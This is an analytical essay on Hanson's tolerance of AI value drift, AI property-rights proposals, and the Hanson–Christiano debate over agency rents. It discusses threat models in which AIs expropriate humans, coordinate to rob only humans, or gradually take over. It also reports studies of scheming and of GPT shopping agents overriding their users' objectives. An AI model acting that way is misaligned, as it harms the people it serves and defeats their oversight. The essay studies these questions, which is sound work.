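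When readers took Hanson to mean that robots' values don't matter, he added that they make some difference, but that people's obsession with them distracts from more useful worries. He advised people to live among robots, so that alliances would cut across the two groups. He also wanted robots to keep the peace among themselves through the same institutions they use with humans. If robots settled their disputes with each other through a separate legal system, they could rob humans without damaging that system, so people have to arrange part of their protection in advance.

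Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pointed out that "shared values" can mean two things. Two people who each value their own pleasure share a value in one sense, but neither gains anything from it. In the other sense, an AI would value a person's pleasure as much as the person does. Grace thought this would in principle be far better than trading with an AI that wanted something else. If humans owned 1% of the economy, they could buy roughly what that 1% is worth by trading with AIs, whereas AIs that wanted what humans want would use the other 99% for human ends too.

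So even if Hanson is right that people could survive among minds with different values, they might still lose almost everything they could have had. Grace nevertheless agreed with him that, in practice, people should rely on AIs obeying simple rules rather than having the right values. Outsiders can check whether a company gives its staff toilet breaks, but they could hardly judge whether its policy is the best one by some agreed set of values. An AI cleverer than its inspectors would be even harder to judge. Most people will also have no part in building it, so they would have to trust the builder's goodness and competence to get its values right, but they can check whether it obeys a simple rule. She made an exception for an AI that takes control of everything almost immediately.

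### Assadi's defence of property rights

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, has taken up a version of Hanson's argument. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting AIs own things, so that they would have something to lose if they rebelled. He defended the idea in a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He would give rights to later AIs with fairly consistent goals, not to the models of the time. The later AIs could demand wages, make contracts and own land or shares. Humans might do no work and live off their investments.

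Salib and Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other, whatever it does, though both would prefer peace. If AIs could hold property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could make many small trades that a war would end. According to Assadi, Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will still want human labour. Assadi's own argument doesn't depend on this, which brings it closer to Hanson's.

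Assadi asks why the other forty-nine American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They could win a war, and they have the votes to change the constitution. He thinks they refrain because everyone else would realise they might be next, and would have less reason to work or invest. His historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the 80% fall probably overstates the damage from expropriation alone.

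A simple calculation shows how much fear the argument requires. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all property, and the AIs could take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose also that the precedent adds a probability δ that the AI will later lose everything. It gains on average only if

(1 − δ) / (1 − *h*) > 1, which means δ < *h*.

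If humans own 1% of everything, an AI should leave them alone as long as the precedent of taking their property would add more than one percentage point to the risk of losing its own. If humans own 60%, the threshold is sixty points. This calculation leaves out the costs of fighting and lost investment, which also protect humans. But it suggests that fear of being next protects small holdings much better than large ones, as Hanson expected for his ancients. When AIs first acquire property, humans will own nearly everything, so the temptation to take it will be greatest then, although the AIs will probably also be at their weakest.

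Filan doubted that AIs would be afraid, because they could draw an obvious line between those who produce something and those who don't, and humans would be in the second group. Assadi replied that weaker AIs will see better ones coming and will not want a rule that idle owners lose everything, because although they may be useful today, they will eventually be idle owners too.

This works only if AIs expect to become obsolete. Filan suggested that they might not, because progress might eventually run out or engineers might keep upgrading them in ways that would not work on human brains. Assadi thought that even AIs that did not fear obsolescence might hold back, because weaker AIs could go on strike. Filan objected that an AI that seized a weaker AI's computers could fill them with copies of itself, which the other states could not do if they conquered Alaska. Assadi answered that the weaker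 AI might wreck the computers first, and they agreed that nobody knows how easy this would be.

One of Hanson's own suggestions creates another difficulty. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" he wrote that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove their commitment to an action. AIs able to do this could credibly promise one another to rob only humans, and δ would fall towards zero. Assadi argues that even AIs with superhuman coordination would not end up with property rights that exclude humans, but his comparison with Alaska gives little support here, because American states cannot prove their commitments in this way.

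Filan also asked why anyone would build AIs that keep their wages. Assadi expects the first ones to be easy to align, so their makers could train them to hand over much of what they earn. Filan pointed out that people who can do this hardly need property rights. Assadi replied that this ability won't last, because the values of AIs will drift away from those of the first generation as people copy some kinds of AI more than others. Humans will then need a legal system that protects them from AIs that are no longer aligned with them.

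Assadi treats property law as insurance against value drift. Someone who thought drifted futures were nearly worthless could still accept the argument, because it is a forecast of how AIs with strange values would behave, not a defense of those values.

### A long history of changing values

Hanson's attitude to values is clearer in "Two Visions Of Heritage" (9 December 2008). He described our heritage as the innovations that competition had produced in cells, minds, farms and factories, including values as well as beliefs. People gave up many hunting practices when they took up farming. He expected ems to rely much less on biology but keep the human mind, and thought engineers might later move its contents into new designs. Beliefs and values would keep changing throughout. He thought our main task was to avoid disasters and pass on what had accumulated.

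Yudkowsky asked Hanson for an example of a value change that might occur. Hanson suggested that ems might be only mildly upset about dying if many other recent copies of them were still alive, and said this did not seem terrible to him.

This is a fairly mild test of his tolerance. Suppose an em copies herself at noon to do an afternoon's work, and the copy shuts down at six. The world loses six hours of one person's memories, but someone with all her earlier memories carries on. The ems' attitude to death would have changed because death had become less of a loss, and many people alive today might feel the same in their position. Ems who no longer enjoyed anything, or who did not mind if the last copy died, would test his tolerance much more.

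Hanson faced harder cases in a series of recorded conversations in 2023. The game designer Frank Lantz condensed and paraphrased them in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, so the wording is not always the speakers' own. Grace told Hanson that a process with no experience, which only tried to make a number go up, would lack whatever she cares about. He replied that people could get conscious AIs cheaply. He argued that customers who care about consciousness will want AIs that at least seem conscious, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it conscious. She doubted that conscious joy would be cheap to add, or that customers would think much about the long-term ethics. Hanson also dismissed the machine that turns everything into paperclips, because he could not imagine an evolutionary setting that would favour it.

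Hanson says in these exchanges that an unconscious universe is unlikely, but never that it would be fine. His tolerance of value drift therefore depends partly on a belief about which minds competition will produce, and evidence could prove that belief wrong.

Hanson also argued, more philosophically, that he could find no principle for where to stop accepting changes in values. Someone might accept the loss of a song if people still like hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still like music, and the loss of music if they still enjoy something difficult and expressive. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. Not knowing where to stop doesn't justify accepting every change, but it does make it hard to say in advance which changes would be disasters.

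Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought most people from the past would approve of modern values if they had time to reflect. Hanson responded by listing changes that would trouble them, including the abandonment of their gods, less respect for elders and more promiscuity. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galactic civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. But he attributed this to features of biological humans, which AIs might not have.

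A critic at Econlib disputes Hanson's account of the past. Hanson had written that our descendants will probably differ from us as much as we differ from our ancestors, and that historical fiction hides how large that difference is. The critic replies that Shakespeare's characters are at least as believable as those in modern fiction, and thinks human nature is largely constant. If so, values have changed only within fairly narrow limits, and we can learn little from their history about minds without those limits.

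Hanson's argument that AI is nothing new depends on human values having varied enormously. He also expects AIs to inherit a great deal from us. These beliefs are compatible, but the more freely values vary, the less reassuring it is that AIs will start with ours.

### Whether he approves

Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that his vision was "of a universe as it is", not as he wanted it to be. On its own, this leaves open whether he thinks futures with drifted values are good (a high *v* in the earlier worked example) or only that nobody can stop the drift (a *q* close to zero).

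Hanson has since given both reasons. When Grace asked whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what matters to us, he answered, in Lantz's version, that this did not seem "feasible or fair". Forecasters can address feasibility, but fairness is a moral question. He asked why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do.

In the same conversation, Hanson said he feared that people would coordinate worldwide to prevent strange changes, stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He preferred an expanding civilisation, even if its members had very different values. This doesn't show how much he thinks drift would lose, because he was comparing it with stagnation. Someone who rated the drifted future at 0.3 and the stagnant one at 0.1 would make the same choice.

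Hanson was warmest towards AIs in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he argued that they are our descendants rather than invading aliens. He used "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and thought that most human genes in this sense had been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now teaching AIs to express laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs will tend to pass these on when they help to build better AIs. He concluded that anyone with an instinct to fight AIs for being strange is making an evolutionary mistake, and compared them to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case those who left became dominant.

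Hanson does not explain why anyone should want what natural selection favours, so the essay gives a weak reason for preferring AIs to a future under closer human control. Christiano's comparison with an automated PepsiCo applies here too, because a company can inherit much of human culture without its spread being worth anything. But Hanson's list of what AIs will inherit suggests that his tolerance has limits. He recommends AIs partly because they will carry on things that people already love.

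### Fear of the future

Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, argued that even without AI, our biological descendants would soon have values quite unlike ours. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expected that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. These descendants might also become more powerful than us while we were still alive. He thought the foom scenario differed mainly in being faster, involving machines instead of biological descendants, and being less likely to preserve the property of obsolete humans.

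In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson attributed hostility to AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "simply fear of change". He worried that people who saw the future clearly would vote to stop it, as he thought they had done with nuclear energy.

Explaining why people are afraid does not show that they are mistaken. Someone could also accept Hanson's comparison and worry about human descendants as well as AIs, much as Bostrom worried about ems.

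Hanson had also become less confident that the law would protect human property. In 2009 he expected humans to enjoy a comfortable retirement among robots. In 2023 he wrote that hopes of a peaceful retirement were "far from assured", even without AI, if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years does now. He still argued that descendants should be free to change, so his tolerance probably does not depend on believing that human property will be safe.

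Two years later, Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies*, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He summarised them as arguing that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful, and that minds capable of joy, or of anything else worth having, are rare. He answered that the same argument would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He thought that joy was probably common, that past training is some guide to later wants, and that people might have a long time to reward good behaviour and react to bad.

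When some people told Hanson that AI was different because it might change faster, he replied that he was not sure why he should care about clock time rather than the rate of events that the creatures themselves experience. This suggests that his tolerance of drift does not depend solely on expecting it to be slow. However, his hope for a long period of rewarding good behaviour does depend on takeoff speed, because people can reward and correct AIs only while they have some power over them.

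### Warnings about cultural drift

Since about 2023 Hanson has also warned that human culture is drifting in dangerous directions. This need not be a retreat from his tolerance of value drift, because he means something narrower by cultural drift than a change in values. He means drift in features that people find hard to vary within their own social circle, such as norms and status markers. These features improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones die out or copy their rivals.

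In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that the world has moved towards a single shared culture, with less variety than it had centuries ago, weaker selection and more change from within. If a thousand isolated villages each adopt a new custom and a hundred of the customs are ruinous, those hundred villages decline and the others carry on. If the whole world shares one culture and adopts a ruinous custom, there are no healthier neighbours to copy. Hanson sees falling fertility as one result of this shift. He expects population to shrink and innovation to stop, after a bit more than half a century's worth of further progress at earlier rates.

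*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson saying that he feels "betrayed and adrift" and can no longer stay loyal to a culture he has deeply loved. But he objects to cultural drift because he thinks it is maladaptive, meaning that it makes a culture less able to survive and spread, not because it departs from what people value now.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson wrote, "I still say that we should accept digital minds changing their cultures and values". He added that the changes should be roughly similar in style and degree to those humans would have made without digital minds, even if digital minds get there sooner. This limit is loose, because he thinks human values could change to almost any degree.

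Cultural drift has also given Hanson a new reason to welcome digital minds. Like Bostrom, he thinks rapid copying would push digital minds' wages down to subsistence unless regulators prevented it. Bostrom feared for leisure and consciousness under such competition, but Hanson sees a benefit. Poverty, disease and war could then eliminate badly adapted cultures, as they did among humans several centuries ago. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson says we should want all our descendants to thrive, and that this requires healthy cultural evolution. He opposes forcing AIs to follow human culture closely, because they would then share its drift.

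Hanson's 2026 statements continue in the same direction. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift*, Hanson (2026) was a bit more optimistic about a solution if human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls. People resist letting capitalism control more of their own lives, but seem readier to let it control AIs. He thought people might spoil this by protecting AIs from markets out of love, or by tying AIs to human culture out of fear. In *The End of Culture*, from July 2026, he wrote that drift might be fixed soon after AIs replace humans "wholesale in the economy". He recommended that humans learn to manage cultures, adopt more competent governments and persuade people to value adaptation more.

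One reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift* asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Another complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several things. A culture may be good at spreading, at helping its members have children, or at producing AIs that make money for their owners. The second objection is serious because Hanson's main evidence that human culture is failing is the low birth rate, but the market he recommends would select AIs for profit, and modern capitalist societies combine high profits with few births.

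Hanson's warnings are mostly about survival. Someone who tolerates any amount of change can still want to avoid the collapse of civilisation. Hanson judges successors by a similar standard. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Faggella for The Trajectory, he treated the ability to adapt as essential in whatever comes after humanity.

Hanson still prefers some futures to others, even if somebody survives in all of them. He has asked people to try to save cherished parts of present culture from the civilisations that replace it, and has said that he wants to allow a lot of change while preserving some things. This is more than he asked for in 2008, when he spoke mainly of avoiding disasters and passing on what had accumulated. But he has not called for tighter control of AI values to achieve this, and he still lists such control among the things that could prevent a recovery.

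## Hanson and Christiano in 2019: a dispute without a sudden takeover

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both takeoff and values, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed to their dispute. In spring 2019 Hanson had a shorter argument with Christiano, who had just published *What failure looks like*, in which people gradually lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals. Hanson replied on his blog with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Neither man's case depended on a sudden takeover, so their disagreement must have had another source.

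The comparison is imperfect because Hanson and Christiano had different forecasts, even though both had set aside a sudden takeover. Ben Pace's 2020 summary of the discussion places Christiano's scenarios in a slow takeoff, but Christiano expected even a slow takeoff to take only years, and perhaps to end abruptly. Hanson thought human-level AI was probably more than a century away.

### Agency rents

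Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky's fear did not fit what economists know about growth, and that Christiano's did not fit what they know about agents. In economics, an agent is someone paid to act for another person, the principal. The principal usually can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can earn more than the principal would have to pay if she could. Economists call the extra an agency rent.

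Suppose a woman hires a manager for her orchard. A good harvest is worth $200,000 and a bad one nothing. The chance of a good harvest is 75% if the manager works hard and 50% if he doesn't, and working hard costs him the equivalent of $10,000 in effort. If she could watch him, she would pay him $10,000 to work hard and keep $140,000 on average. But she can't watch him or fine him, so she has to offer a bonus for a good harvest. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 25 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $40,000 to make the effort worthwhile. With a $40,000 bonus, he earns $30,000 on average, of which $10,000 covers his effort and $20,000 is rent, and she keeps $120,000.

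Hanson could easily believe that rents grow roughly in proportion to what agents do. If every figure in the orchard example doubled, the manager's rent would be $40,000 and the owner would keep $240,000, so both would gain. He understood Christiano to predict that rents would grow much faster than this as AIs became more capable, until people were far worse off than if they had never used AIs. Hanson knew of nothing in the academic literature that supported this prediction.

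Hanson listed things that economists have found make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results, impatience, and agents being hard to replace or able to coordinate easily. He did not list intelligence. Most models already assume that agents reason perfectly, which makes them in a sense infinitely smart, and the agents' rents in these models are usually modest. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter advisers to choose from, and suspected the child would do better.

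Even if Hanson was right about intelligence, AIs may differ from human agents in other ways on his list. A thousand copies of one system could probably coordinate more easily than a thousand human managers. But copies are also easy to replace, which should lower their rents.

### What the models assume

Christiano replied in the comments that these models also assume an infinitely smart principal. He thought most economists would treat a gap in intelligence like a gap in information, since a principal who can't work something out is in much the same position as one who hasn't been told it. On this view, smarter agents are harder to manage because of an information gap, a reason already on Hanson's list.

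Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause trouble, such as what an agent knows about his own ability and effort, and that smarter agents don't obviously have more of that information. This seems to overlook that people who don't understand an agent's work may be unable to judge his effort. A man who knows no tax law can see how much tax he pays, but he can't tell whether a more diligent accountant would have saved him half of it.

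Another commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, pointed to a deeper problem with the standard model. It cannot produce the outcome Christiano feared, because a perfectly rational principal never hires an agent who would leave her worse off than having none. The orchard owner can refuse to pay a bonus and let the manager do the minimum, which still brings her $100,000 on average. This is true however clever he is, because in the model she understands everything he might do.

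She can lose much more if she overlooks something. The manager might mortgage the land, buy fruit with the money and present it as a good harvest, and her bonus would then reward him for ruining her. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted the economist Daniel Garrett for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), and he gave a grimmer example. Someone might reward an AI for reducing carbon dioxide without thinking of a chemical reaction that would do it by indirectly killing everyone. Garrett said such a model is easy to write down, and that economists may ignore it because its conclusion follows so immediately. He warned against concluding from the literature that such perverse incentives cannot occur.

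Hanson said that some models combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't show huge extra rents. When a reader later asked which models he meant, Hanson gave search terms and links to three papers. The reader reported that the principals in all three were either perfectly rational or limited in the same way as the agents. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Two papers are not much support for a general claim that smarter agents are safe, or for the opposite claim, and Hanson had challenged his critics to produce a model in which a gap in intelligence makes agency problems large.

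Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing research gives little evidence for or against either Christiano's scenario or Yudkowsky's. Its results depend heavily on the details of each model, and the situations economists have studied are very different from the ones people fear from AI. But they thought new models could help estimate how much AIs would earn. Rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, but competition lowers them, and AIs are easy to copy. Wei Dai asked whether enough competition would eliminate the rents. In the orchard example, equally good managers might bid up to $20,000 for the job, which would return the whole rent to the owner. Carlier and Davidson then revised their claim that agents will get some rents, saying only that AI agents could.

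Hanson complained that people make the same criticism of all economic theory, because its assumptions are often wrong and its conclusions sensitive to them, and that one could say this of theory in any field. He was right that a model can be useful despite an unrealistic assumption. But these models leave out the gap in understanding that he and Christiano were arguing about, so they can hardly show that the gap is harmless.

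### How ordinary rents could shift power

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect extremely high rents, but thought ordinary rents would make AIs rich enough to compete with people for influence. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He thought AI would probably make people richer too, but would reduce their share of influence over the future. A war or a race for scarce resources could leave them worse off in every sense.

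In the orchard example, this could happen if AIs managed all the orchards and saved their whole rent of $20,000, while the owners saved $12,000 of their $120,000. The AIs would then do 62.5% of the saving, though they would receive only a seventh of the gains. If this continued, they would eventually own most of the wealth, even though no owner had ever made a bad bargain.

That result requires AIs to keep what they earn. Hanson and Christiano agreed that this was the crucial point, and that ability alone would not make AIs rich. Hanson compared AIs to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence but could not take the part called agency rents.

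Christiano's original reply to the blog post had baffled Hanson, who took it to deny that the essay was about an agency problem. In September 2019, Hanson recalled in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he had thought the agency problem was the whole point of the essay. He said that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and if that was Christiano's only worry, he didn't see why this change would do it more or more suddenly. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's original reading was reasonable, because Christiano had written that people would get richer "for a while", which suggests that they would later get poorer.

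### Rival kingdoms and deposed kings

We could estimate the rents perfectly and still not know what AIs will do with them. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an agent who spends her wages on a gun and shoots the principal. Economists do not count the harm to the principal as an agency rent. Whether it happens depends on police, courts and armies, and much of the remaining disagreement was about forecasts for such institutions.

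Christiano thought Hanson's child monarch would suffer when the king next door got smarter advisers. The contest between the kingdoms would become too complicated for the child to follow, so the child would have to defer to advisers more and more to keep up. Hanson asked for a model in which giving two competitors smarter advisers leaves both worse off.

Suppose two monarchs each value personal control at 3. If both keep control, each scores 0. If only one hands decisions to advisers, that monarch gains an advantage worth 5 but loses control, scoring 5 − 3 = 2, while the other scores −5. If both hand over control, the advantages cancel and each scores −3. Each monarch does better by handing over control whatever the other does, so both end up at −3.

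The model leaves out the wealth that smarter advisers might create. If better roads and harvests were worth more than 3 to each monarch, both would gain from the change. So two people could agree about how the competition will go and still disagree about whether it is bad, because one values control more than the other does.

They also disagreed about property rights. Christiano wrote that these are not that secure, and are especially weak in space. He thought that if AIs greatly outcompete people, people will probably lose their influence over the stars even if they are wealthier than before. He said he had no strong view about the chance of outright war, and that it did not matter much to his scenario. Hanson replied that nobody has bothered to define rights in space because almost nobody can use them yet, and that people will work harder on them when they become useful. This is a sensible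 account of how property law usually develops, but if AIs are doing most of the work in space by then, people may have little say in what the rights are.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought Hanson had looked at the wrong kind of agent. Economists mostly study places where strong institutions punish anyone who cheats too badly. Politics has often been less orderly. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that Hanson's case depended entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AIs from abusing their power, and that we can't count on this.

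Hanson answered that a few betrayals hardly show that smarter agents are worse on average. Another commenter suggested that a better test would be whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones. If the rates were the same, a larger gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser would not seem to matter much, but nobody in the discussion had the figures. Edward also hadn't chosen Richard from a pool of candidates, as Hanson's child does, so his case is better evidence about weak institutions than about clever advisers.

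But another reader pointed out that the average may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose each of a thousand powerful systems has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disastrously betraying its owners. The average system is very reliable, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will betray its owners. How much damage one betrayal does again depends on institutions, specifically on whether the law and the other systems can contain it.

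Carlier and Davidson partly accepted Armstrong's point. They agreed that most models assume courts can enforce contracts, and that this assumption would be implausible if people were too weak to punish an AI, for instance after a very fast takeoff. They found the assumption more plausible while AIs were about as smart as people, or if powerful AIs did the enforcing. They also expected people to stop using AIs that wouldn't keep their contracts. A commenter doubted this, because people might accept small losses from unreliable AIs for larger benefits and discover the real danger only later. Even in a dispute without foom, the pace of change affects how far anyone should trust institutions.

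### When to start work

In a separate objection to Christiano's argument, Hanson wrote that even if agency problems with AI turned out to be unusually severe, this would not justify trying to solve them "so far in advance of knowing about their details". He compared doing so to worrying about cars, television or nuclear weapons in the year 1000.

Hanson told AI Impacts that he favored waiting mainly because people will know more later and will still have the resources they save now. He thought useful work on a problem usually begins once there are concrete designs to examine. When his interviewers suggested that researchers could at least build up a field in the meantime, he replied that it makes sense to build a field only shortly before you need it. He still wanted some people working on the problem, because somebody has to keep checking whether the time has come to do more. A dozen seemed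 fine to him, and perhaps a hundred if the work was interesting for other reasons. He was more bothered that AI risk took up so much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future.

None of this requires a relaxed attitude to values. Someone who thought a future run by AIs would be worthless could still agree to wait if she believed that AI was a century away and that early work would be wasted. Someone who tolerated a lot of drift might want to start work immediately if she expected a war with AIs in ten years. Christiano wrote that he was scared even if people had several years, but he was referring to how long a takeoff lasts, not how soon it begins.

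Hanson's advice to wait has aged worse than the rest of his argument. His estimate of at least a century now looks much too long, and researchers can already test agents that were once hypothetical. In 2023 a comment under his post pointed to *Of Models and Tin-Men* by S. Phelps and R. Ranson, which tested language models in a simple online shopping task. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-4, the more capable model, was more rigid, while GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what. One shopping task is very weak evidence about whether smarter agents are worse.

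*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same economics to scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals of its own. It argues that AI researchers have recently coined terms, such as "covert subversion", for behaviour that economists who design incentives had already defined. This supports Hanson's view that people who worry about AI can learn from economics. It also weakens his reason for waiting, since there are now actual systems to explain.

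### A comfortable retirement or a say in the future

One reader of the exchange, probably Wei Dai, thought the two sides were comparing different outcomes. In a comment addressed to Christiano, he quoted Hanson's 2009 hope that people could live comfortably on their savings among law-abiding robots. He then distinguished three futures. In the first, property rights collapse, perhaps in a war. In the second, people keep a small part of the universe and enjoy a pleasant retirement with little influence. In the third, people, or at least human values, have a central influence over everything. He wrote that Hanson seemed to care mostly about avoiding the collapse, while he and Christiano were perhaps more concerned with the difference between retirement and central influence.

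The commenter was not sure why Hanson saw things this way, but guessed that both his beliefs and his values played a part. Hanson might believe that people can do little to bring about the future in which they have influence, and his values might make retirement almost as good as that future.

Either reason could produce Hanson's advice without the other. Suppose a collapse is worth 0, a comfortable retirement *v* and central influence 1. Suppose also that work on law would turn a 10% chance of collapse into a 10% chance of retirement, a gain of 0.1*v*, and that work on AI values would turn a 10% chance of retirement into a 10% chance of influence, a gain of 0.1(1 − *v*). Someone who sets *v* at 0.9 gains 0.09 from work on law and 0.01 from work on values. For someone who sets *v* at 0.1, the figures are reversed. But if this second person thinks work on values would shift the chance by only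 one percentage point, she gains 0.009 from it and 0.01 from work on law, so she should also favor work on law, despite caring far more about influence.

Another commenter added that people's attitudes also depend on what they believe a universe run by AIs would be like. People who value only particular human activities can be fairly sure that AIs won't supply them, but people who value any conscious beings with good experiences have to ask whether AIs would be conscious and enjoy their lives. The broader the range of things someone values, the more their attitude depends on facts about AIs.

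Christiano's side of the diagnosis is fairly secure, because he confirmed it himself. He told Carlier and Davidson that people care about their fraction of influence over the future, not only about their short-term wealth. They were a little puzzled about why the fraction should matter more than the total, and suggested that because resources are finite, more influence for AIs means less for people. This explains how a person can get richer while losing influence, but it gives her no reason to mind unless she thinks the AIs would use their share for something worse.

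Hanson's remarks to AI Impacts fit both suggested reasons. He said that throughout history people have had "relatively little control about where this is all going", a forecast that someone who hated the result could share. He also said he did not think AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would, which is partly a judgment about what has value. He accepted that anyone who thinks our specific values are especially valuable and fears drift should worry, with or without AI.

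## How takeoff beliefs and drift attitudes influence each other

Hanson said that people who fear value drift should worry about it with or without AI. If he is right, they should not worry much less because of a new takeoff forecast. But two views can be logically independent and still influence each other. A person's forecast may change what kind of drift she expects and how harmful she thinks it would be.

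### How speed changes the kind of drift

A local takeoff could lock in one set of values almost immediately. In Yudkowsky's account, the winning system's goals shift for a while and then freeze, so the outcome depends on which goals it has at that point. A dispersed takeoff gives people more time to notice and correct bad goals, but also more time for competition to change what minds want over successive generations.

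Suppose, with invented numbers, that a local takeoff has a 30% chance of locking in good values, worth 1, and otherwise locks in worthless ones, so its expected worth is 0.3. Suppose also that in a dispersed takeoff, each new generation of AIs would lose 1% of the remaining worth, but people prevent half of that loss. The future then keeps about 61% of its worth after 100 generations, 30% after 240, and less than 1% after 1,000.

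Someone who judges drift this harshly has reason to fear both kinds of takeoff. Which one she should fear more depends on how long the drift continues. 240 generations would take 240 years if a new one appeared every year, but only twenty if one appeared every month. If she expected a local takeoff, she would want to get the values right in advance, whereas if she expected a dispersed one, she would want people to keep the power to correct mistakes.

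Someone who tolerates value drift might dislike a local takeoff for the opposite reason. If she expects later generations to want better things than we do, her main objection will be that values stop changing.

A dispersed takeoff can also permanently settle who controls most resources. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the first settlers beyond the solar system would claim nearly all the resources our civilisation will ever have. They think AI could make this settlement happen within years or decades by causing explosive industrial growth. If the resources went to whoever arrived first, a few parties might control most of them from then on, even if none had overpowered the others.

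### Power and small differences in values

A forecast can also affect someone's attitude to drift if they think small differences in values do more harm as power grows. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two sets of values may lead to the same ordinary choices because the options are limited. A very powerful mind can search a much larger range of options, where the two sets may lead to different choices. The best option by one set of values may then be no better than a random one by the other. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison to railway lines that share a track through the city and end up in quite different places.

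Suppose an AI values human joy, but also values each paper flower at a hundredth of a unit of joy. At first, a tonne of material can produce either one unit of joy or ten flowers. The AI scores these at 1 and 0.1, so it uses all its material for joy, and nobody notices that it also values flowers. Later, better technology lets the same tonne produce either five units of joy or a thousand flowers. These score 5 and 10, so the AI now makes only flowers, even though its values haven't changed.

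The result depends on the AI never tiring of flowers. If it valued both goods with diminishing returns, for instance by maximising

ln(joy) + 0.01 · ln(flowers),

it would spend about 1% of its resources on flowers however powerful it became. Carlsmith writes that the general argument is not airtight, and that people who rely on it need to say much more about when the agreement breaks down.

Expecting AI to become very powerful can make someone less tolerant of value drift even if her own values haven't changed. She might happily leave a small firm to an AI whose values had drifted but refuse to leave it a galaxy. This depends on how powerful she expects AI to become eventually, though, and a slow takeoff could lead to as much power as a sudden one.

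Sharing power among many such minds might not help. Carlsmith doubts that a world of AIs that each want to make a different kind of office supply would be much better than a universe of paperclips.

### How easily a future could lose most of its value

Some ways of losing value don't require extreme optimisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider futures in which humanity survives but makes no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, and ask how many of these futures would achieve most of what was possible. They give extinction a value of 0 and an exceptionally good future, at the 99.99th percentile, a value of 1. A "mostly-great" future scores at least 0.5 and a "eutopia" at least 0.9. They define these scores using gambles, so a future scores below 0.5 if an even chance of extinction or a future with value 1 would be better than that future for certain.

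Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which about a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free and at peace. They think a single flaw could deprive even this society of most of the value it could have had, perhaps without anyone in it noticing. Its people might own digital minds and treat them much worse than they could have. Or they might give digital minds the vote, and these minds might multiply faster than humans and soon control most of society. On moral views that give human values special importance, this peaceful change could lose almost everything worthwhile.

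They illustrate the problem with a future whose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future here, the value is about 0.48. At the 75th percentile, it is about 0.034, or 7% of the best. In this model, only about one future in 65 is at least half as valuable as the best.

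The critical essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's factors can never be negative, although people could easily create a future worse than nothing. This omission is serious when thinking about drift because, if drifted minds might suffer on a vast scale, preventing drift could be worth more than the model suggests.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that their conclusion follows from quite different moral views. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because it could have affected about 20 billion galaxies. Other views put a ceiling on value. On such a view, one good solar system might get more than halfway to the ceiling, and one bad solar system might count against a future just as heavily. In that case, a civilisation spread over 10²²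 stars would not be mostly great if life around just one of them were bad.

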